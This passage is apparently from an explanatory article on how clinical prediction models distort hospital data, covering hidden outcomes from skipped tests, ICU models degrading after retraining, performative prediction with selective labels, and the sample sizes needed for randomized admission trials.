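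The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same when they tested Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, on the same cases.

In an emergency department, the uncertain cases are patients whom clinicians admit and the model would send home. If they made up 10% of arrivals, the range would be up to 20 points wide. A range that wide might be tolerable for bail, where a quarter of the cases led to a new offense, but it is too wide to be useful when perhaps one arrival in a hundred dies, unless the hospital makes an assumption about how these patients would have fared at home.

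### When a model's advice hides outcomes

Once clinicians act on a model's advice, the model affects which outcomes the hospital records. Corbin and colleagues simulated this with laboratory tests. They trained three models on data from Stanford patients to predict whether a test for hematocrit, troponin I or sodium would be abnormal. When a model predicted either result with high confidence, an alert would advise the doctor to skip the test.

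If doctors follow the advice, the results that were easiest to predict disappear from the data. Only the harder ones remain, so the model seems to have got worse. In the simulations, the AUROC calculated from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital that trusted this figure might scrap a model that was working as intended. The same could happen with a triage model if clinicians use it to send home the patients with the most confident predictions.

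Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, those tests go ahead and each result counts 20 times. This weighting recovered the true AUROC on average, but the estimates became erratic as the withheld share approached zero.

Randomly withholding a model's output works less well for admission decisions. When a hospital withholds an alert about a test, it still sees the result because the doctor had already decided to order the test. But if it withholds a model's advice to send a patient home, the clinician may send the patient home anyway. Random withholding therefore removes the selection that the model added, but not the clinicians' own.

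### When a model's advice changes outcomes

A model that helps doctors prevent deaths can also distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with dangerous laboratory results would die, and a model's warnings help doctors save 15 of them. A new model trained on these patients will estimate a 15% risk for the same results. If doctors become less vigilant because of the lower estimate, some future patients who would have been saved may die.

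Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with 130,000 intensive care admissions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the patients came from its own hospitals in New York and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the size of the losses:

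| What the hospital does | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Retraining is the usual remedy when a model's performance declines, but HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that no way of updating the ICU models reliably maintained their performance. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients received care influenced by a prediction, because most proposed corrections need that information.

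In these simulations the hospital recorded every outcome, but treatment had changed some of them. A model that influences admission would change some outcomes and leave others unrecorded.

### The retraining loop

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study what happens if an organization keeps retraining. "Performative prediction" means prediction that changes the population it is about. Their loop has four steps:

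1. The organization puts its current model into use.
2. New cases arrive, and their features and outcomes may depend on that model.
3. The model scores each case, and the organization sees the outcome only if the score is above a threshold.
4. The organization retrains the model on the newest data and starts again.

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model back. When the organization sees every outcome, earlier theory shows that the loop converges to a stable model if

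η = εβ / γ < 1.

ε measures how strongly the population responds when the model changes. β measures how much a change in the data can alter the push that training gives the model, and γ how steeply the training error curves upward around the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by η at most. If η is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Stability only means that the model suits the data it produces, and Valdrighi and colleagues caution that a stable model can be far from the best one.

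A mortality model trained on past admissions can cause harm when it guides new ones. Suppose an emergency department has so far admitted every patient of a certain type, whose risk of death is 1% in hospital and 6% at home. A model trained on these admissions predicts a 1% risk. If the department then admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 2%, it will start sending these patients home, and their risk will rise to 6%.

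If the department traces deaths at home, the next model estimates these patients' risk at 6% and the department admits them again. The model after that estimates 1%. The estimate keeps switching between the two because a small change in the model causes a large change in outcomes. If the department has only inpatient data, the estimate stays at 1%, because these patients go home, their deaths go unrecorded, and no later dataset contains anything to correct it.

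Hidden outcomes can cause such errors even when the model has no effect on anyone's risk. If the model overestimates a group's risk, the department admits those patients and sees that most survive, so retraining on inpatient data tends to correct the error. If the model underestimates the risk, the patients go home and their outcomes stay hidden, so the error tends to persist after retraining.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the damage can be as large as the model's form allows. Their example has two types of case, and every case has the outcome. The model has a single weight, so it can raise its prediction for one type only by lowering it for the other. When it is trained on all the outcomes, the best compromise is to predict 50% for both types. But the model accepts only the rarer type, 10% of the total, and is retrained on only those cases. Retraining pushes the weight as high as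 it will go, which makes the prediction for the other 90% as low as possible.

They propose a more cautious version of retraining. For each case with no outcome, the organization specifies a range for the risk, and training guards against the worst case within the range. The resulting model eventually stays within a distance of

κ / (1 − η)

from the stable model, where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round. κ is smaller when fewer outcomes are missing or the ranges are narrower. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the cautious version ever settles down, only that it stays within this distance.

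To narrow the ranges, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar risks. Suppose an admitted patient has a 3% risk, and a slightly different patient who went home can differ from that by at most two percentage points. The second patient's risk is then between 1% and 5%. Outcomes of admitted patients can't be used to measure how fast risk changes among patients sent home. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this rate from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

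A simulation tested the method on loan applications over 400 rounds of retraining, with 100,000 applicants in each round. The cautious version ended closer to the stable model than training on accepted applicants alone did. A doubly robust correction became extremely inaccurate, perhaps because a strict threshold leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants.

This approach would be harder to apply in hospitals. In the simulation, the model made every decision from recorded data, so accepted applicants were a fair guide to similar applicants just below the threshold. Clinicians also use what they see but don't record, so a range based on an admitted patient could miss the true risk of a patient with a similar record who went home.

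### Randomizing admission near the threshold

A hospital could break the feedback loop by randomizing some admissions. Clinicians would identify patients for whom they could justify either decision, and a computer would randomly choose half of them to admit. Anything the clinicians had noticed about these patients would then be equally common in both groups, on average. By tracking deaths in both groups, the hospital could estimate these patients' average risk of death if admitted and if sent home, without assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

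Follow-up is an easier way to find out whether patients die at home. Random admission is worth the trouble only for measuring the effect of admission. It would also provide no direct evidence about patients far from the admission threshold, such as those in shock, whom no responsible trial could send home.

This also limits the ethical objection to a randomized trial for pneumonia, which Cooper and colleagues raised about severely ill patients. Randomization is much easier to defend when doctors don't know which option is better, the patient consents, and somebody checks on those who go home. For many borderline patients, the decision already depends on who is on duty, and the veterans' study suggests that neither option is clearly worse for them. Clinicians would need the right to overrule the computer, though each patient they exclude makes the trial less informative about the kind of patients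 who worry them.

Trials have compared home and hospital treatment for carefully selected patients, including some with mild pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, and found generally similar outcomes. But these trials typically enrolled hundreds of low-risk patients, so very few deaths would be expected in either group. They provide better evidence on recovery and complications than on mortality.

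A trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in mortality. The veterans' data are consistent with admission preventing up to about four deaths per 1,000 borderline patients with chest pain. If 30-day mortality were 1.3% among patients sent home and 0.9% among those admitted, a trial would need roughly 21,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Randomizing the model's advice, as in Dane County, is easier to justify because clinicians keep control of every decision. But advice changes few decisions. If it changed 6% of them, and each change had the same effect on mortality as in the previous example, the two groups would differ by only about 0.24 deaths per 1,000 patients. Detecting that would take several million patients in each group. A hospital could learn from such a trial whether a model changes what clinicians do, but it would have to randomize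 admission itself to find out whether the change saves lives.
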